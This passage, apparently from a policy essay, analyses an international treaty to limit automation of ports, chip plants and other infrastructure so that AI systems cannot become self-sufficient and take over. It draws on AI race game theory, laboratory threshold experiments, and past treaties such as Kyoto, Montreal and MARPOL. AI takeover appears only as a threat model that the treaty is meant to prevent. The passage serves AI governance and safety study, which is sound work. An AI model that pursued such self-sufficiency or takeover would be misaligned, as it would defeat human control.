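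A state that pauses in this model can still win the race. It accepts a lower chance of winning against a racing rival in exchange for safety, but has its usual chance against another pausing state. The result that a state may hold back on its own depends on the assumption that only the winner's carelessness is dangerous. If a racing loser could also cause a catastrophe, as in the weakest-link case, a state that held back alone would achieve nothing.

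### How much trust a treaty needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

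Each state should therefore prefer not to race if its rival doesn't. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race, and 0 for being the only one to hold back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will do the same, compared with 83% in the two-state assurance game with automation. Inspections could then be far from perfect.

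The paper also gives an example in which doubt leads to a race. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they build it. Inspections that reduced the 20% to less than 10% would change their decision without changing any of the payoffs.

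A related model shows how good inspections would have to be. It comes from *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of AI chips with built-in devices that could report how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. An agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, and a catastrophe or a lost race is worth 0. If one state cheats, a race begins once the other finds out. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

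If the rivals are equal, the side that cheats starts with a 50% chance of winning, which rises with whatever head start it gets before the other side notices. Inspectors only have to catch the cheating quickly enough to keep that chance below 74%. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit would fall to 56%, leaving inspectors little time. By the same formula, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is above a third, no head start is large enough to make cheating worthwhile.

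A state that is already ahead may not want to sign. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other state could offer concessions to make up the difference. They also admit that their model treats conquest by another country as no better than a catastrophe for everyone. A government that would much rather lose to a rival than to an AI has more reason to race than the model implies.

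In models of AI races, agreements that only report violations fail differently from agreements that prevent them. If chips only report how they are used, violations can be detected quickly, but every state still has a large stock of unrestricted computing power that it can switch to dangerous uses as soon as the agreement breaks down. If chips block forbidden uses, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the block gains a larger advantage because its rivals' chips are still restricted.

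Ports would present a similar choice. A treaty could let states install fully automated cranes but require people to supervise them, with inspectors checking that the supervisors were present. Every terminal could then dismiss its supervisors on the day the treaty failed. If the treaty instead required cranes that cannot run without an operator, its collapse would take years to have its full effect. But a state that had secretly stored conversion kits would be well ahead of the others.

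### Paying for inspections while time runs short

States will pay for inspections only if they gain enough from the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines this condition with a limit on how long a treaty can last. In its main example, two countries have paused the development of advanced AI for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the pause, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

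The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. A country that advances alone gets all of that 4; otherwise the two split it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing lowers it by 0.8. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

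This is a prisoners' dilemma only because much of the danger doesn't arise until the second country advances. If one country's advance alone raised the risk to 40%, advancing alone would be worth 2.2, and the same payoffs would produce an assurance game.

A country that discovers a secret advance can restart its own programme in response. The threat to do so is credible if restarting is better than continuing to wait. In the example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. More generally, the share of control that the country would recover, weighted by its chance of surviving the race, must be worth more than the added cost and danger of racing. In the example, the gain is 1.2 and the added cost and danger come to 0.8.

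Inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most violations. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it is not, compared with 2.5 for keeping to the pause. A 32% chance of timely discovery is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat. At that rate, though, a government that cheated anyway, out of recklessness or miscalculation, would succeed 68% of the time. A treaty that governments joined out of fear of catastrophe would probably need better inspections than deterrence alone requires.

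The response window is the time in which discovering a violation still does some good. In Gan's model, it is the time the follower would need to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart, which Gan first sets at zero. The window shrinks even if both countries obey the treaty, because they keep building data centres during the pause, which would give a later secret programme more computing power. Inspections then have to find violations faster and cost each country more.

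| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country's payoff would be 1.0, so by month 24 neither wants to pay. The payoffs with and without an agreement are equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

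If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. It falls to the same date if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. But if the treaty also commits both countries to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

More equal rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original cost of inspections. This is unfortunate, because equal powers are often the ones that most need a treaty. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the catastrophe must also be more damaging before equal states will pause without trusting each other.

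The threat to race can also fail because racing is too dangerous. Gan takes much of the example's timing from a scenario with greater risks, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a cooperative pause has about a 2% chance. At those risks, a leader that discovers a rival's secret advance would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

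All these dates depend on payoffs chosen for illustration and on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind a cheating follower, but once it restarted, it would still be the first to reach the most advanced AI in the model.

### From two racers to many ports

These models apply only partly to infrastructure. An AI race has a winner, while a port that automates a year before its competitors takes some of their business for a year. Later ports may do better, because they can buy cranes whose faults the first owner has already discovered. Abraham and colleagues say this could also happen with AGI, and that a large enough second-mover advantage would change the game. Without an advantage in being first, *A* − *B* would be zero and their one-round model would always produce an assurance game. With infrastructure, most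 of the temptation to automate comes from the yearly gains instead.

Discovering cheating late is therefore less serious on the commercial side. In Gan's model, a country that cheats for long enough wins everything it wanted, whereas members of an automation treaty could still take away a port's future gains after several years of cheating. But a response after a takeover would be useless. Inspectors could reasonably spend more time on a chip plant than on a container terminal of the same size if the plant did more to make AI self-sufficient.

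Restraint is harder with more players. Roussel and colleagues expect this but leave it out of their model, and the RAND researchers leave it for future work. If the contest in the first row of the *W* and *σ* table is extended to 20 equal states, racing is the only equilibrium until a catastrophe is 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, rather than 1.6 times. States would pause without trusting one another only if a catastrophe were more than 17.7 times as bad, rather than 8.9 times. When 19 others are racing, a state that pauses has about a 1% chance of winning, so its caution hardly affects the risk.

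Trust also becomes harder to establish with more states. In the weakest-link version of the 20-state example with a rivalry transfer of 1, a state should keep to the limit if it is more than 60% sure that all 19 others will. If it judges each state separately, it must be about 97% sure of each. Even with the generous payoffs of Katzke and Futerman, it would have to be 89% sure of each, compared with 11% sure if it had only one rival. If only three countries could house a complete industrial base, the problem would be much closer to the two-player models.

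Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often threaten a country's security by exposing its secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best for technologies that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that a country has not built into its economy and armed forces. A superintelligence project might meet both conditions, since it would need conspicuously large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

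Ports and power grids are already part of every country's economy, and armed forces rely on them. An inspector who examined a grid's control software to see whether people still made the decisions would also learn how to attack the grid. Checking crane cabs and counting staff would reveal much less, which is another reason for a treaty to regulate visible equipment where it can.

Inspectors would also have far more to check. Large AI systems need a limited number of big data centres, but an automation limit might apply to thousands of ports, mines, substations and plants. A longer response window could help offset the extra cost, because in Gan's formula the rate at which inspections must find violations is inversely proportional to the length of the window. If it took four years to automate enough infrastructure to matter, rather than the 12 months of the AI example, the required rate would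 fall to a quarter. Inspections could then cost four times as much for the same monthly chance of a discovery without raising the total cost.

### Would robots shorten the response window?

The window for infrastructure is probably long today because cranes and chip plants take years to build, but it might shrink. An automation limit could keep robots out of ports while factories kept making them for warehouses, farms and homes. If those robots could do many kinds of work, a government that decided to defect could move them to the docks. The stock of robots available for a sudden violation would grow with each year of compliance, just as data centres keep growing during a pause in AI development.

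Robots would also speed up some responses, such as punishing a defector by automating one's own ports. But the window for responding could still shrink, because robots do not help governments notice a violation or agree on what to do about it. Suppose a defector needs 48 months to automate enough to cause lasting harm. The other states need 12 months to detect the violation and agree on a response, then 24 months to automate in reply, which leaves them 12 months to spare. If robots halve building times for both sides, the defector needs 24 months and the others need 12 + 12 = 24, which leaves them no time to spare.

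A trade penalty requires no building, so on the same figures it would leave 36 months to spare at first and 12 after the halving. If robots halved the building time again, that margin would disappear. Governments might therefore have to revise a treaty written when automation was slow, replacing slower punishments with faster ones and eventually authorising some of them in advance.

The comparison with computing power has limits. A data centre can switch from one program to another within minutes, but a specialised warehouse robot may be no use on a quay. Robots also wear out, so a stock would not keep growing without maintenance. Robots that had never worked in a chip plant would lack its staff's unwritten knowledge. The window would shrink quickly if Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, and slowly if Lee is right that firms will prefer cheap, specialised machines.

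A broader treaty could slow the process by limiting the number of general-purpose robots in each country, including those in permitted jobs. This would affect many more businesses and require countries to give up more to join. Counting the robots without limiting them would be less demanding. Gan suggests that a long pause on AI could require faster detection over time. An automation treaty could speed up detection by requiring more frequent inspections whenever a country's stock of suitable robots passed an agreed level.

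## What laboratory experiments show

The models of coalitions, thresholds and races assume that governments work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Researchers have tested some of these models by having people play them as games for money. Their clearest finding is that groups usually avert a disaster if they know exactly what would trigger it, and usually fail otherwise. This makes an automation limit less likely to hold, because nobody knows how much automation would make AI self-sufficient.

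### A target that groups have to reach together

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they lost everything with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

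A player who pays a fair share gives €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The target is therefore clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that many groups fell just short. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have paid almost enough to reach the target and still face the full risk.

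Milinski's players could see what the others had paid but could not announce their plans. Announcements seem to help a great deal. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used the same sums in dollars but let each player propose a group total and pledge an individual amount. Neither was binding, yet nine out of ten groups gave at least $120. The comparison is rough because players in groups that missed this target were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money.

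Pledges can also help a group recover from an unfair start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which, for the first three rounds, the computer made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left the second three richer. When the players could then choose how much to pay, the richer three went on paying much less. But if players could make pledges, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and the group was much more likely to succeed. States that had automated early would enter an automation treaty in a similar position to the richer players.

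In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, talking had little effect on committed free riders. It helped because cooperative players kept paying even when their group had fallen behind.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett's theory predicts that doubt about a threshold can turn an assurance game back into a prisoners' dilemma. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

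In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips. In the others, a spinning wheel on a computer screen determined afterwards how many chips the group had needed (100 to 200), how much each player would lose (€10 to €20), or both. Players again made proposals and pledges before buying anything. The table shows averages for each group of ten.

| Version | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought |
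|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, four bought enough chips to have some chance of avoiding the loss. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four suffered the loss when the wheel was spun.

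The difference comes from what a player gains or loses by buying one fewer chip. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and each player is about to buy 15. A player who buys one fewer saves €0.95, which is the €1 price minus the €0.05 return, but loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, the missing chip makes that loss at most one percentage point more likely. This costs the player only €0.15 on average, which is less than the €0.95 saved. But the chip can be worth €2 to the whole group, twice its price, so the players are in a prisoners' dilemma.

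Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't weaken the deterrent in this way, because a player who withholds a necessary chip still causes the full loss. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than ten times what the player saves by withholding the chip.

Players also kept their promises more often when they knew the threshold. Then, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, whereas about four in five bought fewer when they didn't know it. Many said afterwards that they had made their proposals to encourage others to give. So if governments didn't know where the danger began, their ambitious promises would be weak evidence of what they intended to do.

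Each of the two failures with a known threshold came from one player who bought far fewer chips than promised, so there were two such players among the 200 who knew the threshold. If states were equally reliable and acted independently, each of the 20 states in the running example could be about 83% sure that the other 19 would all keep their word. In the weakest-link version with a rivalry transfer of 1, a state needs to be only 60% sure.

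### How precisely states would need to know the threshold

The theory also predicts how much doubt players can tolerate. If every threshold within a range is equally likely, buying enough chips to be safe is an equilibrium only when

range of possible thresholds ≤ loss / net cost of one more chip

In this game the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges above and below this limit, with ten groups in each version.

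| Possible thresholds | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where it was predicted to. Players who knew the threshold to within 7% either way still failed every time. Even with the narrowest range, where success was possible in theory, only four of the ten groups guaranteed it, while the other six each had at least a 30% chance of success.

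The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Ten groups is also a small sample, and eight successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Hurlstone and colleagues ran a more independent test with 240 people at an Australian university. Of the groups that knew they needed $120, nine out of ten gave at least that much, compared with three out of ten groups that knew only that the target was between $0 and $240.

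The groups that were uncertain about the threshold still cooperated. They gave $101 on average, while the theory predicted about $11 from self-interested players. The best total for the group was about $107, because guaranteeing safety would have taken all the players' money. They cooperated nearly as well as they could and still had only about a 42% chance of avoiding the loss. If the range of possible thresholds is very wide, even fully cooperative states might decide that complete safety requires too great a sacrifice.

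The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty about the trigger the states in the 20-state example could tolerate. Suppose they think the number of automated countries that would trigger a takeover is equally likely to be anything from one up to some maximum. The table shows how large each state's loss from a takeover must be for full restraint to be an equilibrium.

| Trigger could be as high as | Loss needed with a rivalry transfer of 1 | Loss needed without rivalry |
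|---|---|---|
| 1 country | 120 | 25 |
| 2 countries | 240 | 50 |
| 5 countries | 600 | 125 |
| 10 countries | 1,200 | 250 |
| 20 countries | 2,400 | 500 |

With the loss of 200 used in the example, rival states can keep to the limit only if they are certain of the threshold, but without rivalry they could keep to it even if the threshold might be as high as seven. Reducing competition between ports could therefore help as much as better research into the threshold.

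Every government might fear a takeover and sign the treaty, then automate its own ports and chip plants anyway because it thought that doing so probably wouldn't determine whether a takeover happened.

The experiments may even make the problem look easier than it is. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that in earlier studies of uncertain thresholds, players knew the probabilities. Governments don't know them for AI. They would have to choose between forecasts like Cotra's and Lee's, and each government could choose the one that best justified what it already wanted to do.

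### Warnings that come halfway through

Governments might learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues also tested this. After five of the ten rounds, they unexpectedly told some groups that the target was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Without a warning, three out of ten groups gave at least $120. Four out of ten did when told the wider range, and seven out of ten when told the narrower one. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the seven gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

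In this game, a dollar paid in the last round counted as much as a dollar paid in the first. But under an automation limit, states might already have too many robots in place when a warning came halfway through. Barrett and Dannenberg have a similar worry about climate warnings, which they expect to come late and think may be too imprecise to change what countries do.

### How many players join

Other experiments tested the prediction that only about three players will form a coalition. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 500 students in groups of ten for ten rounds and paid them for one round drawn at random, about €11 on average. Players chose how many tokens to contribute, and each additional token cost more than the last. A selfish player would contribute 5, but the group would do best if everyone contributed 50.

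| Rule | Members predicted | Average number of members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | None | None | 12.3 |
| Members do what is best for the coalition | 3 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members do half as much | 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members accept the lowest minimum any of them proposes | 3, though other sizes are possible | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten players must accept the lowest minimum proposed | 10, by design | 10 | 22.1 |

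The standard prediction of a three-member coalition was nearly right. The coalition achieved little, although in the last five rounds it did better than no coalition, because contributions without one fell over time. Burger and Kolstad had studied coalitions a year earlier, but their players either contributed or didn't, as in the 20-state example, so that design can't show what happens when a treaty requires less of its members.

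Asking for half as much attracted no more players, although it should have doubled the coalition to six members. A milder limit likewise added no signatures in the 20-state example. More players joined when they had a say in the terms. The average coalition grew to five when each member could propose a minimum and the lowest proposal bound them all. Larger coalitions chose less demanding terms, perhaps because they were more likely to include somebody who proposed a low figure.

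An automation treaty could copy this rule by letting governments join first and then decide how strict the limit should be once they knew who the other members were. But the improvement in the experiment was modest, and contributions stayed far below the 50 that would have been best for everyone. The higher average in the last row came from a rule that nobody could refuse, and no treaty can impose such a rule on states.

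The software also made coalition members keep their commitments. Dannenberg and colleagues mention an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues in which members could cheat, but could also pay an outside enforcer to prevent it. Average contributions fell, although in theory the option should have helped. If states reacted the same way to paying for their own inspectors, inspections meant to protect a treaty's limits on automation could weaken them.

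### Trade penalties and minimum participation

Since nobody can remove all the doubt about a threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend creating an assurance game by other means, such as trade penalties. They tested this on students in groups of five in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019). In each of 25 rounds, a player handed in a red or a black card. A red card gave 2 tokens, worth €0.04 each, to every player, and a black card gave 5 to the player who handed it in. These are the payoffs of the 20-state example without rivalry, with red standing for restraint.

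Groups could vote to link the cards to trade. If they did, players with red cards and players with black cards put tariffs on each other. (Nordhaus's simulations of a climate club assumed that outsiders would not retaliate.) When the gains from trade were large, a red card then paid better than a black one only if at least three of the other four players also chose red. When the gains were small, all four had to choose red.

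Under one voting rule, a single vote linked trade for the whole group, and nobody had to play red afterwards. The other rule worked like a minimum-participation clause. The link took effect only if three of the five players voted for it, or four when the gains from trade were small. Those who had voted for it then had to play red for five rounds.

| | A single vote is enough | Minimum number of votes |
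|---|---|---|
| Large gains from trade | 19 of 20 groups tried the link, and 15 of them coordinated well | 19 of 20 groups tried the link, and almost all coordinated well |
| Small gains from trade | All 20 groups tried the link, and fewer than half coordinated well | 15 of 20 groups tried the link and coordinated well |

With the minimum, groups were slower to try the link but more likely to succeed once they did. Support for the link grew from one vote to the next, whereas it wavered under the single-vote rule. Players earned more overall with the minimum, especially when the gains from trade were small.

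This result supports holding back an automation treaty's trade penalties until enough states have joined. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether governments would keep their word, because the software forced players who had voted for the link to play red. Groups also had four chances to vote, so they could learn from a failed attempt. Governments that had just fought a costly trade war over automation might not be willing to try again.

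### From students to governments

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could lose at most €20 by missing the threshold, and the experimenters set aside enough money to ensure that nobody lost any of their own. In the theory, states that face a larger loss are willing to cooperate despite greater doubt about the threshold. A laboratory cannot reproduce the fear of losing a country, so experiments with small stakes cannot show whether political leaders would do the same. Leaders might instead refuse to believe in a danger that was expensive to prevent.

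The games also lasted an hour or two at most, and no player faced an election between rounds or could leave the consequences to a successor. Players couldn't cheat in secret, because they saw what the others had contributed. In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games, all the players had the same amount of money and stood to lose the same amount. States that agreed to limit automation would differ in their ports, rivals and beliefs about AI.

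Some of these differences could make governments more cooperative than students. Diplomats can negotiate for years, offer payments and draft detailed rules, while Barrett and Dannenberg's students exchanged two numbers and then made a single decision. But governments under pressure from port operators and semiconductor companies may be less generous than the students, who bought about 77 chips per group when they didn't know the threshold, although the theory predicted none. The students did so partly because ten of each player's chips were very cheap.

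The success rates are therefore a poor forecast of how often states would succeed. The differences between versions of the same game are more informative, because the same kinds of people played each version for the same stakes. If the students were unusually generous, that could explain why contributions were high overall, but not why they fell by half when the threshold became uncertain.

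## What past treaties show

Governments have sometimes faced the same choice as the students, with whole industries at stake. Four agreements required them to give up a practice that made or saved money: the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, the tanker-design rules of the shipping convention MARPOL, and the Berne Convention of 1906, which banned matches made with white phosphorus. Kyoto mostly failed. The problems the other three addressed largely went away, though it is harder to say how much the treaties contributed.

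Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to get states to join, get members to comply, and require a substantial change in behaviour, all at the same time. Improving one often makes another worse, since states that face stricter penalties may insist on weaker limits. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and all members complied, but it didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

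### Kyoto and the self-inflicted penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average in 2008 to 2012. Each country paid for its own cuts while the whole world shared the benefit, and its heavy industry could lose business to countries without limits. Countries had much the same temptation to defect as the states in the 20-state example with rivalry.

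The Kyoto Protocol would come into force once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced 55% of the industrial group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36% of those emissions, refused to ratify. Russia, with 17%, could then block the treaty by itself, and it ratified only after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada and Japan also demanded more, and according to Barrett, they ratified only after winning generous credit for the carbon that their land and forests absorb.

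Some members of the Kyoto Protocol could meet their targets without cutting emissions. Russia had promised to stay at its 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were already 29% below that because of economic upheaval. Ukraine's were 55% below. Both could sell their surplus as permits, so other members could comply on paper without anyone's emissions falling.

A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. Members never made this penalty legally binding, and it would have been mild even if they had. If a cut costs the same in both periods, putting off 100 tonnes of cuts and making 130 tonnes five years later is like borrowing at 5.4% a year. A government that discounted the future at a higher rate would have preferred the penalty to complying.

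Barrett points out a worse flaw, which is that the offender had to punish itself. It could refuse to join the next period without a generous cap, or miss the next target too and carry the penalty forward. Other members could suspend its right to trade permits, but this would have moved the permit price against some of them, so they might have been reluctant. An automation treaty would have the same weakness if its penalty for automating one port was a promise to return two others to human operators later.

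Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. Canada gave notice in 2011 that it was withdrawing, and it left the treaty before anyone could enforce the penalty for missing its target.

The European Union tried to get other countries to limit their emissions by making its own effort conditional on theirs. In 1992, it proposed a carbon tax if other rich countries adopted one too, and at Kyoto it offered a 15% cut on similar terms. They turned down both offers. In an assurance game, offers like these should succeed. The refusals suggest that the other governments saw the situation as a prisoners' dilemma, or did not think the cuts were worth making at all.

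### Montreal: threats, payments and cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies put in refrigerators and spray cans. A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken customers from the treaty's members. The treaty came into force once 11 states that together used at least two-thirds of the world's supply had ratified it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes its spread from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations. Developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010.

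The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading in the banned chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Barrett considers this the main incentive to join, and says the threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out. He also lists advantages that had nothing to do with the treaty's design. CFCs did a lot of damage, mainly by causing deaths from skin cancer, and replacing them cost fairly little. The companies that made them were also the best placed to make the substitutes, which gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

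In *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*, Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024) put less weight on coercion and attribute the protocol's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. As part of that equity, rich members agreed from 1990 to pay the costs of poorer ones, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by mid-2007. Poorer countries also had more time to comply, although they had to reach the same end point.

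The order of events doesn't show whether money or trade restrictions persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the offer of money, so the prospect of a trade ban had not been enough. But the first trade restrictions took effect in 1990, the same year as the offer, so either could have changed their minds. Russia openly broke the rules in the 1990s, then changed course in response to large payments and threats to its trade.

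Cheap substitutes for CFCs probably did the most to make the Montreal Protocol work, because they kept the necessary threats and payments small. If replacing CFCs had cost ten times as much, poorer countries would have asked for far more money, and the trade ban might not have outweighed the savings from staying out of the treaty.

Payments can also backfire. A scheme under Kyoto paid factories in poorer countries to destroy HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Barrett cites Michael Wara's calculation that factories could earn almost twice as much from these payments as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. If an automation treaty paid governments not to automate their ports, some would announce automation projects just to be paid for cancelling them.

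The members of the Montreal Protocol had also planned to restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs during manufacture. Experts judged the restriction impracticable, and it never took effect. A tariff on goods made or shipped by automated facilities would face the same difficulty.

### Tankers that had to dock somewhere

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast for the return voyage, then pump the oily water out before loading again. A 1954 treaty limited these discharges, but inspectors could rarely see what crews did at sea. MARPOL, which governments adopted in 1973 and revised in 1978, also regulated the ship's design, requiring new tankers above a certain size to have separate tanks for ballast water.

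MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, required large new oil tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks took up space that could have carried oil, so an owner saved money by leaving them out. An owner could also register the ship in a country that had not joined. MARPOL therefore let members inspect any tanker that called at their ports and stop it from sailing if it lacked the required equipment. Members had to treat ships from non-member countries no better than their own. The treaty came into force in 1983, after at least 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it.

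A rule of this kind gets stronger as more countries enforce it. Suppose the tanks cost an owner 5 a year and access to each of 20 equally important countries is worth 1 a year. If only four countries enforce the rule, the owner does better to ignore it and avoid those countries, but if six enforce it, the owner does better to comply. Once most tankers have the tanks, another country can join at almost no cost because the ships that serve it already comply.

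Separate ballast tanks became standard on new tankers, and MARPOL's members now own nearly all the world's merchant tonnage. According to an article published by LSE, shipping has improved its record on oil spills, while the public pays little attention to its other environmental effects. Spills from accidents are a different problem from dumped ballast water, so the better spill record is only loose evidence that the tanks worked. The article also describes the Trident Alliance, a group of large shipping companies that wants strict enforcement of environmental rules so that competitors can't undercut its members by breaking the rules.

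The change from watching tanker crews to inspecting their ships' tanks supports a rule about crane cabs rather than one about software. But an automated crane doesn't travel to foreign inspectors as a tanker's equipment does, so members of an automation treaty would have to act on the cargo. This may be easier for ports than for mines or power stations, because shipping papers name the port where a container was loaded. Members could refuse containers from fully automated terminals, or charge more to unload them. Exporters would then have a reason to route containers through a human-run port, and customs officers would have to check for this.

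### Matches and the fear of foreign competition

White phosphorus made a cheap match that would strike on any surface, but its fumes destroyed the jawbones of people who worked with it. Andrews (1910), in *Phosphorus Poisoning in the Match Industry in the United States*, traced 82 cases among workers at just three factories. A safe substitute was available, and the president of one company that had made matches with it and then stopped estimated that it raised costs by less than 5%.

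Andrews found that many manufacturers would gladly have stopped using white phosphorus, but none could afford to switch alone. The company that held the American patent on the substitute offered to let its competitors use it on equal terms if the law banned white phosphorus. Belgian manufacturers had said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban once other countries adopted one. These companies were in an assurance game, in which each was willing to switch if its competitors did, and they wanted governments to require all of them to switch.

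Most governments first tried to make white phosphorus safer to use in match factories. They required ventilation, dental inspections and separate washrooms, and limited how much phosphorus went into the paste. Many manufacturers broke the limits, and workers continued to fall ill. Britain, which had much better inspectors than the United States, tried strict rules for ten years before it banned white phosphorus. Finland had banned it in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, and neither had seen a case of poisoning since. A ban on fully automated cranes might similarly be easier to enforce than detailed rules about how people should supervise them.

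Finland and Denmark could act without a treaty because their own workers' health benefited. France also had a domestic reason to move quickly, since the state owned the match factories and had to pay for the poisonings. In the 20-state example, each state's restraint creates 40 of safety, but the state itself receives only 2. If it received all 40, it would limit automation on its own, because automating is worth only 24 to it, even with a rivalry transfer of 1. A state that limits automation does keep the benefit of protecting its crane operators' jobs, but it shares the protection against AI takeover with the other states.

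Countries that exported matches were more reluctant. In 1905, an international conference proposed a ban, and a question in the British Parliament described the proposal as conditional on the assent of all the states and also of Japan (Hansard, 1905). The condition would have protected exporters from being undercut. Figures in *Trademarks as “Global Merchants of Skill”* (da Silva Lopes and Tomita, 2022) show that Japan was the world's largest match exporter in 1912–13, with 823,000 cases against Sweden's 389,000.

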